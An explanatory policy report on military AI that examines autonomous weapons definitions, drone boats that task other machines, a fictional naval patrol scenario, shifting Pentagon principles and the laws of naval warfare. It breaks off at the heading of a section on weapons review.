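# Responsible military AI: safeguards for autonomous weapons and for machines that give orders to other machines

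## What responsible AI, autonomous weapons and orders between machines mean

Responsible military AI means the principles, rules and engineering practices that armed forces use to try to keep artificial intelligence lawful, dependable and under human authority. It applies to office software as well as to weapons, but the hard cases are autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select targets and engage them (use a weapon against them) without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or groups of targets, that a human has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system selects targets itself while an operator watches and can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. Governments word these definitions differently, which can affect how a lawyer classifies a particular machine.

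Such weapons are decades old. Since about 1980 American warships have carried the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can open fire on an incoming missile by itself, because a sailor would react too slowly. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the more urgent change is that armed forces now use machine learning in a wider range of settings than they used those earlier, more tightly bounded systems. The Phalanx targets small objects flying at the ship at great speed, and almost nothing innocent behaves like that. But nearly everything a patrol boat meets is innocent, including fishing boats, ferries, tankers and yachts.

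An uncrewed surface vessel sails with no one aboard, under remote or autonomous control. Armed forces already deploy these vessels in groups. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) reported that American soldiers in the Philippines used a swarm of autonomous boats as a security screen while an Army supply ship approached port. The Royal Navy (2025) has rigid inflatable boats that can work together as a "wolf pack", and it expects them to operate without direct human control "in time". Some uncrewed vessels also carry smaller craft. If a boat's own software decides when to launch a drone, one machine has given an order to another.

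### The steps of an attack

Officers call the sequence that leads to an attack the kill chain. It begins with detection, when a radar echo, a sound in the water or a shape in a camera image shows that something is there. Software has long done this, and does it well within the range of its sensors. At a US Navy technology exercise off Port Hueneme, California, in August 2025, the company Andrenam fixed its sensing system to four buoys around the harbour entrance. Its chief executive said the system could detect quiet uncrewed underwater craft at 200 to 300 yards and larger surface vessels at over three kilometres (Varela, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence, Unmanned Vehicles Work in Sync During Naval Technology Exercise*).

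Next, software joins successive detections into a track, a record of where one object has been and where it is heading, and labels it. "Vessel" is an easy label and "fishing vessel" is harder. "Hostile" is a different kind of label because it does not depend on shape. A smuggler, a naval militia and a fisherman may all have bought their boats from the same yard. Developers have reached the middle of this range. Darkhive, another company at Port Hueneme, flew a drone with software that can identify and classify surface vessels, Varela reported. NIWC Atlantic, a US Navy engineering centre, tried automatic target recognition on uncrewed boats during exercises with the 6th Fleet. Jamie Lyle, one of its researchers, spoke of the time savings to come "when machines can reliably distinguish friend from foe", which describes what the technology would bring if it worked that well.

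The next step is to decide whether to attack, with which weapon, when, and at what risk to anyone nearby. Software can produce an answer to each of these questions. For example, a program can compare a label, a position and a list of permitted targets and return "attack" or "hold". Most of the argument about autonomous weapons is about whether such a comparison can replace a commander's judgement, and no demonstration at sea settles that question.

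The attack needs the least new technology, since guided missiles have steered themselves for generations. During the RIMPAC naval exercise off Hawaii in 2026, an uncrewed Saildrone Surveyor fired two Lockheed Martin missiles at a simulated fast boat. The vessel sailed itself, but a remotely operated Navy system handled fire control and people made the decision to fire, according to TechRadar's *Lockheed carries out missile launches directly from a drone boat* (2026). Ukraine's Magura drone boats have shot down Russian helicopters in combat with adapted air-to-air missiles. After an attack, a person or program assesses the damage and decides whether to strike again, which would restart the sequence.

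Software exists for every step, but the evidence that it works well enough is very uneven. Companies publish detection ranges and successful runs but rarely how often the label was wrong, even though every later step depends on that label.

### When one machine tasks another

Machine-to-machine tasking means that one machine gives another a job to do, with no human decision between the two. The tasking chain is the whole sequence of machines and people from the first sensor detection to the final action. Much of the communication between machines is not tasking. A drone that sends a boat a picture supplies information without assigning a job, and a boat that passes on an operator's command only relays it. Orders that people write for a machine to follow do not count either. At the Gray Flag exercise in September 2026, for example, US Navy staff wrote a mission plan that set out what an MQ-20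 Avenger drone was to do and when, sent it to the aircraft and watched it fly the plan (Ceder, 2026).

In the best-known early example of one machine giving orders to another, the machines were relaying a person's instructions. In August 2016, the US Navy hosted a demonstration in Narragansett Bay, Rhode Island, with three unarmed, uncrewed craft: the Submaran, a surface vessel from Ocean Aero; the Marlin, a ten-foot underwater vehicle from Lockheed Martin; and the Vector Hawk, a four-pound aerial drone carried in a canister on the Marlin. The Submaran sent an acoustic signal through the water to the Marlin, which surfaced and launched the Vector Hawk, and the drone sent back video. Popular Science's *Robot Submarine Launches Drone At Command Of Autonomous Navy Ship* presented this as a future "where robots command robots". Lockheed Martin's release (2016) quotes one of its engineers as saying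 that the craft completed the mission "cooperatively and completely autonomously", but it also explains that the Submaran relayed instructions from a ground control station. AIN (2016), an aviation news service, reported that the Marlin's operator commanded the launch. According to Tomkins (2016), in *Unmanned air and sea vehicles coordinate together*, all three craft also reported their status to the ground station, from which people could command each of them.

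HavocAI, an American maker of small autonomous boats, comes closer. "The only kind of humans involved are in tasking," its chief executive, Paul Lwin, told Defense News. A person might order the boats to watch a stretch of water, and the boats then exchange messages continually to divide the work and settle how to carry it out. Software on one boat affects what another boat does next, and no one approves each change. Lwin mainly described using the boats for surveillance, but he also said that customers could start to use them "as weapons systems right away".

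Singsit (2025) reported in December 2025 that HavocAI had run boats and aerial drones together without GPS in a later trial. Navy Leaders' *HavocAI Hails GPS-Denied Air-Sea Autonomy Milestone* quotes the company's claim of "autonomous execution of the full kill chain", which it made alongside a claim that the system recognised and tracked a designated vessel. The same article says people used a single screen to monitor and task all the craft, and NextGen Defense described one operator synchronising several platforms. Neither account mentions a live weapon, so the "engagement" at the end of the chain may have been simulated. It is also unclear who or what chose to begin it. In a 2026 test with Lockheed Martin, three of HavocAI's Rampage boats teamed with underwater drones from Vatn Systems, and Army Recognition noted that the software linked simulated craft with physical ones.

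The clearest public case of software simply assigning jobs to machines is a resupply mission at Port Hueneme, and the account of it mentions no weapons. A program from the company NODA AI ran the mission with eight systems from five other vendors. NODA AI's chief of staff said that the firm's "central AI reasoning engine" writes code on the spot that allocates tasks across a mixed team of robots and synchronises them. Varela also recorded that aerial drones fed what they saw back into the program. People chose the scenario, and the software worked out which machine should do what.

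ZeroUSV, a British company, announced in August 2026 that its 12-metre uncrewed boat Oceanus12 had launched two smaller surface drones off Plymouth. The drones were C-Stars, made by Oshen, which run on sail and solar power and carried sensors to collect sound. The company's release, published by The Maritime Executive as *ZeroUSV Achieves World First with Autonomous Deployment of Surface Drones*, discusses "autonomous deployment" at length but omits who gave the order to launch. It is consistent with either the boat's software choosing the moment or an engineer on shore pressing a key to trigger a mechanism. The next trial is to involve four C-Stars.

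The Seahawk shows how far one navy has gone in deploying uncrewed vessels. In October 2026 this mid-sized American trimaran sailed with the aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt and its escorts, becoming the first uncrewed vessel too large to stow aboard a ship to accompany a deployed carrier group. Leidos delivered the Seahawk unarmed in 2021, mainly to carry surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines. The Navy has not disclosed what it carries now. The Navy's acting secretary, Hung Cao, invited an audience to "imagine having more guns out there", which hints that the service wants armed uncrewed vessels but does not show that the Seahawk is armed. The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* does not mention the Seahawk giving orders to other machines.

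What about a vessel that directs aerial drones? Developers have built most of the parts:

- In Britain, a launching station aboard ACUA Ocean's remotely operated vessel Pioneer put up a tethered surveillance drone automatically, as Marine Technology News' *ACUA Ocean, Teledyne FLIR Defense Complete UAS, USV Demos* describes. The drone carried no reported weapon.
- The Quickfish, a 40-knot uncrewed boat from Seasats, carries six one-way strike drones, and its makers have launched such drones at sea. Human pilots launch and fly them over a satellite link, according to MarineLink's *Seasats Integrates Neros Drones into Quickfish USV*.
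- At a US Navy exercise off Key West, the information ran the other way. A Textron aerial drone marked targets with a laser, and an uncrewed Textron boat fired guided munitions at them. The company's account, in Ocean News & Technology's *Aerosonde UAS and TSUNAMI USV Demonstrate Autonomous Integration in Navy FLEX*, does not identify who authorised the shots. This seems to be the exercise that Army Recognition (2026) dates to 24–30 April.
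- In October 2026 the uncrewed boat MARS launched several underwater craft for simulated attacks on surface targets off California, as MarineLink's *SubSea Craft, NSI Demonstrate Autonomous Systems in Maritime Exercise* relates.

None of these shows an uncrewed vessel whose own software chose to send an armed aerial drone after a contact. Navies do not publish every trial, so such a trial may well have taken place. The U.S. Army's *Redefining logistics* predicts that uncrewed boats and aerial drones will "soon" interact to move supplies without constant human oversight.

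In these announcements, "autonomous" can refer to steering, the launch mechanism, the division of work among several craft, or the choice to act. Only the last meaning concerns who is in command, and company releases leave it vague more often than the others.

### The patrol case

No public demonstration combines all the parts, so this report uses an entirely fictional example, called the patrol case.

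An uncrewed surface vessel patrols a 20-by-20-nautical-mile area of sea for six hours, during which 90 civilian ships pass through. It carries four aerial drones, two with only cameras and two with weapons. When the vessel's radar detects a contact that its software cannot identify, the software sends out a camera drone and, based on that drone's report, can send out an armed one. It gives the drones these orders without a human decision. A remote supervisor follows events over a satellite link that occasionally fails, for up to 40 minutes at a time.

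Ninety ships in six hours is one every four minutes. A ship that crosses straight through at 15 knots spends 80 minutes in the box, so on average about 20 civilian ships are inside. By the time the link returns after a 40-minute outage, about ten ships that the supervisor has never seen have entered, and a ship that was already on the supervisor's screen can have moved ten nautical miles, half the width of the box.

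### The principles of 2020 and 2021

The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI on 21 February 2020. Its deputy secretary reaffirmed them in a May 2021 memorandum, which applied them to all the department's AI "of any scale", for war and for office work, and expressly named AI-enabled autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2021). The principles are short and general. The table summarises each one and gives an example of a requirement that an inspector could check on the vessel in the patrol case. These examples have no official standing.

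| Principle | Substance | A requirement to check on the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People exercise appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI | The software will not start a patrol until a named officer has signed the mission limits: target types, area, duration and number of engagements |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | For each type of civilian ship common in the area, the rate at which the software mislabels it as hostile stays below a fixed ceiling |
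| Traceable | Relevant staff understand the technology and its methods, and can audit its data sources, design and documentation | An officer from outside the project picks any drone launch from the log and can find the sensor data, the software version and the rule that led to it |
| Reliable | Each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and testing covers safety, security and effectiveness within them for the whole life of the system | A written list gives the sea states, light and traffic in which the vessel may operate, with a test result for each, and the software refuses to launch drones outside them |
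| Governable | The system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and it is possible to disengage or deactivate it if it misbehaves | On a stop order, every drone breaks off within a stated number of seconds, and with the satellite link cut, every drone returns or holds as its instructions lay down |

The right-hand column needs numbers that the principles don't give, such as the level of a ceiling or a time in seconds. Because the principles use words like "appropriate" and "minimise", whoever writes the specification chooses those numbers, so two navies could adopt identical principles and build vessels of very different quality.

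The equitable principle concerns bias, which here means that errors fall unevenly. Suppose the vessel's software learned from images that showed many container ships but few wooden fishing boats. It could score well on average and still mistake fishing boats for attack craft several times as often as it does other vessels. Measuring accuracy separately for each type of ship would reveal the problem. Such mistakes endanger the fishing crews and could also lead a commander to waste the two armed drones on harmless boats.

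The governable principle calls for an ability to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves, but it does not specify whether a person or an onboard device should do so. This is a problem in the patrol case, where the supervisor may be unable to intervene over the satellite link for as long as 40 minutes. During that time, only a program aboard the vessel can stop the drones.

The 2021 memorandum included some practical measures. It called for testing that combined real-time monitoring, measures of the software's confidence and user feedback, and directed officials to write the principles into the formal requirements for new AI systems. The deputy secretary argued for responsible AI on military as well as ethical grounds, calling its practice "essential for ensuring military advantage".

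NATO followed in October 2021 with six principles of its own: lawfulness; responsibility and accountability; explainability and traceability; reliability; governability; and bias mitigation. Five of them closely match the American principles, though NATO added explainability, so that people should be able to understand an output as well as audit how engineers built the system. The sixth, lawfulness, is not on the American list, but the 2021 memorandum describes the American principles as building on the Pentagon's existing legal duties. Stating lawfulness explicitly had some value for NATO because its members have different treaty obligations.

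### The Pentagon's new definition of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth signed a six-page AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense. One paragraph, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", covers responsible AI. In it, Hegseth ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. He also required models to be free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, a requirement that has since appeared in contract terms. He gave the department's chief digital and AI office 90 days to write benchmarks for "model objectivity" and told it to align all existing AI guidance with the strategy.

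That paragraph lists what the department will no longer accept but does not define responsible AI. Hegseth defined it three days later in a speech at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth said responsible AI now means "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely" and within the laws that govern the department. Hegseth added, "Gone are the days of equitable AI."

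Compared with the five principles, the new definition keeps law, which bound the department anyway, and security, which was part of reliability. It adds truthfulness. It no longer names equity, and it omits the duties to make a system auditable, to test it within defined uses and to be able to switch it off. Truthfulness suits a chatbot that answers an analyst's question better than it suits the recognition software in the patrol case, which receives no prompts and holds no opinions. For such software, "truthful" can only mean that its labels are correct. To find out whether they are correct for fishing boats as well as for tankers, an engineer has to run the same test that the equitable principle would have called for.

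Hegseth's case for the change rests on speed. He described military AI as a race, and told his officials to accept that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An adversary that fields better software a year sooner may win battles however thorough American reviews are, and commercial models improve so quickly that a year-long review approves something obsolete. The memorandum therefore sets a target of 30 days between a model's public release and its deployment, and creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The complaint about usage policies also has a democratic argument behind it, which Hegseth did not spell out, that elected governments and courts should determine what a country's forces may do, rather than software companies through their terms of service. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s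 new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) pointed out that the Biden administration's 2023 strategy had also pressed for rapid adoption of commercial models, so some of this was less of a break than it sounded. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*, outside experts said the new strategies could give the Pentagon's scattered innovation offices needed structure.

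The argument for moving fast is strongest where mistakes do little harm. If a program that drafts supply requests goes wrong, a clerk notices and the vendor repairs it within days. Hegseth wanted this cycle of experiment and feedback. But the memorandum also covers weapons. One of its seven lead projects, Swarm Forge, is to find new ways of fighting with AI, and another, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management, up to and including "kill chain execution". A mistake with such systems, such as an armed drone striking a ferry, would also produce feedback within days, but it could kill people first.

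Abou-Elias and Hartung, researchers at the Quincy Institute, a think tank that argues for military restraint, made a related complaint in *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*. They wrote that the department would measure success by the rate of adoption, not by reliability or performance. This is a little unfair, since Hegseth also ordered measures of "mission impact". But he set deadlines for measuring the pace of deployment, called for no measure of how often systems fail, and listed test and evaluation among the areas in which officials must remove "blockers".

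Mark Dalton of the free-market R Street Institute accepted that military AI needs factually accurate outputs but doubted that anyone could define objectivity in 90 days. In R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, he asked what objectivity would mean for software that assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends which targets to strike first. Such outputs are judgements about uncertain things, and there are no known correct answers to score them against. Dalton also worried that if AI trained on intelligence data went wrong, the office that collected the data, the office that ordered its release and the contractor could each blame one of the others.

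Defense One raised the objection most relevant to weapons. Under the new approach, a use of AI need only meet the legal standard for any use of force, yet Hegseth did not withdraw the older policy that gives humans a special role in autonomous weapons. Commanders might therefore interpret their duties differently or ignore some of them. The article calls the older policy "meaningful human control", a phrase used by campaigners and many other states. The American wording is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as in the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*. This difference does not weaken the objection, because "appropriate" is at least as open to interpretation as "meaningful".

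MeriTalk (2026) reported that by February 2026 military officials were describing a struggle to balance speed against safety as they carried out the strategy. The written rules gave them little help. Hegseth neither named nor revoked the five principles of 2020. Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, reissued in January 2023, requires AI in weapon systems to be consistent with those principles. After January 2026, an officer buying the vessel in the patrol case could cite the directive to insist on a separate error rate for fishing boats, while a contractor who wanted to leave it out could cite the speech.

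## Deciding which machine in the chain is an autonomous weapon

An officer buying the vessel in the patrol case needs to know what kind of weapon it is, because that determines which rules apply. In the United States, certain autonomous weapons need senior review, an additional approval from top Pentagon officials. US policy does not ban these weapons, although some senior officers have believed that it does. Gregory Allen's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives examples, including an Army colonel working on defences against drones who said that policy required a human to authorise an engagement. "He is simply wrong," Allen wrote. Anyone who makes the same mistake has a strong reason to argue that their own system is not an autonomous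 weapon.

### The Pentagon's definitions and the Red Cross's

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator. This category includes operator-supervised weapons, which must be designed so that operators can stop an engagement in time even if the weapon malfunctions. A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire and steer the weapon to its target.

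The classification depends heavily on how the same glossary defines target selection and operators. Target selection means "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". A specific group must be discrete, such as "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels", rather than a general class or type, such as every boat of a certain model. An operator is "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", so one machine cannot serve as another's operator, even though in 2023 the Pentagon dropped "human" from the term "human operator" used in the 2012 directive's definitions.

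The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that these definitions rest on the operator's role in choosing targets, not on how sophisticated the software is. A crude device is an autonomous weapon if it picks its own targets, but crossing an ocean by itself does not make a boat one.

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which works to uphold and develop the laws of war, defined autonomous weapon systems as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". A person activates or launches the weapon, which then triggers a strike by itself when its sensors detect something that matches a "target profile", a generalised description of a kind of target. The person does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.

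The two definitions classify most weapons the same way, but not all. A naval mine that explodes when it senses a ship's magnetic field fits the Red Cross's wording, but the directive excludes mines by name. The directive counts homing missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the chosen ship is in view when the seeker switches on. If two ships are in view and the missile hits one of them, it has arguably selected a target in the Red Cross's sense, whatever the crew intended.

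The definitions also differ on timing. Suppose an operator approves an attack on one boat and lets a drone choose any moment in the next five hours. The drone is semi-autonomous under the directive, which lets software choose when to fire. Its status is less clear under the Red Cross's definition, because the operator does not know when or where the strike will happen, and in five hours the boat could have tied up beside a ferry. The Congressional Research Service notes that states have no agreed international definition, and they are still negotiating one at the United Nations.

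### A vessel with no warhead

These definitions are easiest to apply when one machine both chooses the target and attacks it. The Congressional Research Service describes a lethal autonomous weapon as identifying a target and then using "an onboard weapon system" to destroy it. In the patrol case, the vessel may choose the target but has no warhead, and the drone that strikes may only be following an order.

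A contractor could use this split to argue that neither machine is an autonomous weapon. The vessel cannot engage anything, so it is an unarmed platform, which the directive excludes. The drone engages only the target it receives, so it selects nothing and must be semi-autonomous.

The drone does not count as semi-autonomous when the vessel's software selects its targets, because a semi-autonomous weapon engages targets selected by an operator, and an operator is a person. The vessel is hard to describe as unarmed, since it carries two armed drones on its deck. More importantly, the machines should be classified together. The directive takes its meaning of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, which defines it as a combination of one or more weapons with the equipment, people and means of delivery that they need to be self-sufficient. A Patriot air-defence battery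 has its radar, control station and launchers on separate vehicles, and officers treat the whole battery as one weapon system. The vessel and its drones are the same kind of combination.

Almost any military machine depends on satellites, charts and fuel, so the combination needs a boundary. A workable boundary includes each machine whose output determines, without a human decision in between, whether an attack happens or which target it hits. This includes the vessel's recognition software but excludes a navigation satellite, which supplies a position and has no part in choosing the target.

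### Four versions of the patrol case

The table sets out four ways to program the same vessel. The names are only for convenience.

| Version | What the vessel's software does | What selects the target | Class under Directive 3000.09 | Class under the Red Cross's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scouting | Sends a camera drone to look at a contact | Nothing does | Not an autonomous weapon system | Not an autonomous weapon system |
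| Approval | Proposes a target, and sends an armed drone if a human approves | The human | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous if the attack follows promptly |
| Strike | Picks a target and orders an armed drone to attack it | The vessel | Autonomous, taking vessel and drone together | Autonomous |
| Search | Names an area and sends an armed drone there | The drone | Autonomous, even taking the drone alone | Autonomous |

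In the scouting version, one machine gives another an order, but neither selects a target for attack. If the camera drone reports "possible attack craft" to the supervisor, it has only pointed out a potential target, which the directive permits even a semi-autonomous weapon to do. But if the software can send an armed drone in response to that report, the attack depends on the camera drone's identification, so the camera drone is part of the weapon system along with the vessel.

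If all four versions are settings in one program, the vessel has autonomous modes as well as harmless ones, so a navy's promise to use it as a scout does not make the whole vessel a scout. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously.

The approval version is semi-autonomous because a person decides which ship to attack, even though the software does the work from the first detection to the recommendation. It remains semi-autonomous if the link is lost, provided the drone keeps to the ship that the person chose. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, was similar. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes operators selecting the final target groups on their screens and drones that could adjust their flight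 and carry on after losing the radio signal. But if the vessel's software treated 60 seconds of silence from the supervisor as consent, the vessel would count as the strike version whatever its screen displayed, because a silent supervisor would not have selected a target.

In the strike version, the vessel and drone together select and engage the target without a person choosing it, so the system they form is autonomous. It might also qualify as operator-supervised, a label that opens some exemptions from senior review, but the supervisor can watch and call off an attack only while the satellite link works. A drone flying at 60 knots reaches a ship five nautical miles away in five minutes, so the vessel could use both its armed drones well before a 40-minute outage ended. The navy knows before the patrol starts that the link will sometimes fail, even if the manufacturer argues that it designed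 the system for supervision and that a broken link is a fault. For the system to qualify as operator-supervised for the full six hours, its software would have to hold back the armed drones, and recall any already in flight, whenever the link went down.

The search version is the easiest to classify because the drone finds, chooses and attacks a target by itself. Allen's CSIS article describes a similar weapon, the Israeli Harpy, which has been in service for decades. In its autonomous mode, the Harpy circles over a region for up to nine hours, waits for radio emissions that match a stored library of enemy radars, and flies into their source. Its maker calls it an autonomous weapon, and it does not need machine learning.

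The vessel still matters here, because it decides when to launch a weapon and over which water. The Red Cross's definition refers to a person activating or launching the weapon, which is hard to apply here because no person launches this drone. The sensible reading is that the officer who started the patrol activated the whole system, since a navy could otherwise escape the definition by having a machine launch the weapon.

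A human who names a small enough area has sometimes, in effect, selected a target. The directive's rule on homing missiles works this way. In the patrol box, about 20 civilian ships share 400 square nautical miles. If they are spread at random, a circle with a radius of one nautical mile around the intended target has roughly a one-in-seven chance of containing at least one civilian ship. With a radius of two nautical miles, the chance is nearly one in two. The directive doesn't specify how wide the circle can be. But if the vessel's software draws the circle, the weapon is autonomous however small the circle is, because no person has selected a target.

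### Tightening the definitions or extending them

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews of it. The memorandum prompted a debate about how much of the directive's glossary to rewrite.

That July, Noah Tan argued in Just Security for tightening the existing definitions rather than replacing them. In his main example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The drones might then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Tan thinks this arguably breaks the chain of human judgement, because the commander chose a specific group that no longer exists as such.

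The same thing could happen at sea in the approval version. A supervisor approves an attack on three boats sailing together in the middle of the box, and they then split up. At 30 knots, each could be ten nautical miles away after 20 minutes. A circle of that radius covers almost four-fifths of the box and would hold about 16 of the 20 civilian ships. If the drone has tracked all three boats since approval, it is still attacking what the supervisor chose. If it lost them and now looks for boats of the same type, it is selecting targets itself. The directive supports this reading because it excludes types of target from its definition of a group, but it does not deal with a group that breaks up after approval. Tan's proposal to spell out such cases would therefore help.

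He also points to weapons that can do more than their users allow. Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate as a swarm, and the company has marketed them as supervised by an operator. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision to attack, so in practice the Altius reportedly works as a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can" select and engage targets, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that "is intended" to engage only what an operator has selected. A drone with a locked autonomous mode arguably meets both definitions. A clearer rule would establish whether a software lock is enough to make the patrol vessel semi-autonomous, or whether the navy has to remove the strike and search functions.

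Tan's approach helps less with the strike version. He recognises that autonomy may come to lie in a "larger mesh" of connected platforms and asks the Pentagon to clarify this, but he proposes no wording. The existing text works when one contractor supplies the vessel and its drones as a package, because they plainly form one weapon system. It is harder to apply when the parts come from different sources.

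*Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 CSIS paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, proposes rewriting the central definition to deal with this. It points out that the directive's test concerns a function, selecting and engaging targets, but that people still apply it to the object that delivers the force, such as a drone. Increasingly, the software that combines sensor reports and assigns targets to weapons is what selects the targets. The proposed definition of an autonomous weapon system covers "any agent" that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or "running as the software that commands one and directs the force".

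They expect such software to spread because drones take so many people to operate. A typical Ukrainian or Russian mission needs three to six people to hit one target with one small piloted drone, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Bondar and Mande want American forces to build software that works with any maker's drones, so that an Army surveillance aircraft, for example, could direct a Navy munition that was closer to the target. No procurement office would have bought that aircraft and that munition as one system. The software would combine them for a single attack and might choose a different combination a minute later.

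Their definition is most useful here. In the strike version, the vessel's targeting software would be an autonomous weapon system in its own right, even if the armed drone came from another ship and another manufacturer. No one could avoid the label by splitting the purchase into two contracts. In the approval version, a person still chooses the target, so the software falls outside the definition unless it is also capable of acting alone. Because their text says "capable", it would probably cover a program with a locked strike mode, making it stricter than the directive, which relies on intention. In the search version, the drone is covered but, oddly, the vessel's software is not on a literal reading, because it only decides where the drone will search and selects no target.

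A broad definition could also cover ordinary command software, and Bondar and Mande's wording is open to this objection. They write that the directive would then cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That includes programs that schedule refuelling aircraft, translate intercepted messages or keep friendly drones from colliding. If officials had to review all of these as weapons, useful software would be delayed. Reviewers would also have less time for the programs that choose targets, and might start approving everything.

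The proposed definition is narrower than the sentence about anything that can lead to a kill. It covers only software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. An engineer can check this by testing whether a weapon can still attack a target that no person chose if nobody touches a control after start-up. The strike version makes this possible, but a map display, a translation program or a ranked list of targets that waits for a commander does not. The definition is therefore worth keeping, and the broader sentence is best dropped.

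The narrower test might make little difference at present. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June 2026 that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. If that is right, none of the department's command software would meet the definition yet. But the same article reports that the military revised its targeting doctrine in April to envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and some of those systems would meet the definition.

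Under this test, a program that ranks targets on a commander's screen is outside the definition. If an engineer connects its output to the launch command of an armed drone, the program becomes part of an autonomous weapon, even though its code has not changed. A reviewer therefore has to examine both what each program does and how it connects to other programs and to weapons.

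## Checking the system against the laws of war and of the sea

In the strike version of the patrol case, the vessel's software picks the target. This makes the vessel an autonomous weapon system, but does not by itself make it unlawful. The Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander’s Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022) reports the view in the US Navy's legal handbook for commanders that the law of war permits autonomy in any weapon that complies with the rules for all weapons. A lawyer therefore checks the vessel against the same rules as a gun or a torpedo. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions bind the people who plan, approve and carry out attacks. Software cannot hold a legal duty, so a person must make beforehand any judgment that the software appears to make at sea.

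### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Distinction means that an attacker may target only military objectives, never civilians or civilian ships. Kraska (2025) argues in *Distinction, Proportionality, and Precautions in Attacks at Sea* that the list of military objectives is longer at sea than on land. Besides warships, submarines and military aircraft, it includes enemy commerce that sustains the war, which a navy may capture or even destroy. Other civilian ships keep their protection unless they take a direct part in the fighting.

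To apply this rule, the vessel's software would have to establish what a contact is, whom it belongs to and what it is doing. Radar and cameras help identify the type of ship. A flag and a radio identity signal are evidence of ownership, but a crew can fake both. Conduct is the hardest to interpret because its meaning depends on context. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, contrasts two soldiers who fire into dense woodland after hearing movement. The first has only heard rustling, so her attack is probably indiscriminate. The second soldier's attack probably is not, because she is crossing enemy territory and has intelligence of an ambush from that wood. A microphone would record much the same sound in both cases, so the recording alone would probably not distinguish them.

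Heavy civilian traffic increases the share of alarms that are false. Suppose two enemy attack craft enter the patrol box among the 90 civilian ships, and the software recognises 95% of attack craft but mislabels 2% of civilian ships as hostile. On an average patrol, it would raise 1.9 correct alarms and 1.8 false ones, so nearly half of its alarms would be false.

People therefore have to decide before launch which types of vessel the software may treat as targets, and how reliably it must identify them. If Kraska is right about commerce, a navy could put some enemy tankers on the list, but that would be a bad idea for this vessel, since an enemy tanker and a neutral one may have the same design and different papers. A missile corvette with a distinctive hull is a much better target to list.

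Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software can estimate part of the harm from the distance to the nearest ship and the size of the warhead. The advantage depends on the rest of the battle. Sinking a boat that is about to attack a troopship brings a greater advantage than sinking the same boat when it is damaged and heading home, and no formula gives the number of civilian deaths that either would justify. A commander can settle some of this in advance, for example by forbidding attacks within 500 metres of any other ship. The commander has to set that distance cautiously, because the software will apply it in situations that the commander did not foresee.

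Kraska argues that the proportionality calculation at sea counts civilians near the target but not those on board. This rule would be easier for a machine to apply, since no camera can count the civilian cooks and contractors inside a warship. But whether the people aboard are counted would then depend on how the software classifies the boat. If it mistakes another kind of boat for a warship, it will leave out people who may all be protected civilians.

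Precautions are the steps an attacker takes to reduce civilian harm, such as choosing another target of equal military value. On land, attackers must take all feasible precautions. Kraska holds that attackers at sea need take only reasonable ones, because civilians are scarcer there and navies aim at ships instead of individuals. His reasoning fits a fleet battle in mid-ocean better than a box with about 20 civilian ships in it. The rules of land warfare apply when a navy fires at the shore, so a drone that chased a boat onto a beach could become subject to the stricter standard in flight.

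Under either standard, the vessel should normally send a camera drone before an armed one, since a closer look takes only a few minutes. People have to decide in advance what the camera must show and what the vessel should do if fog or spray blocks the view.

### The weapons review

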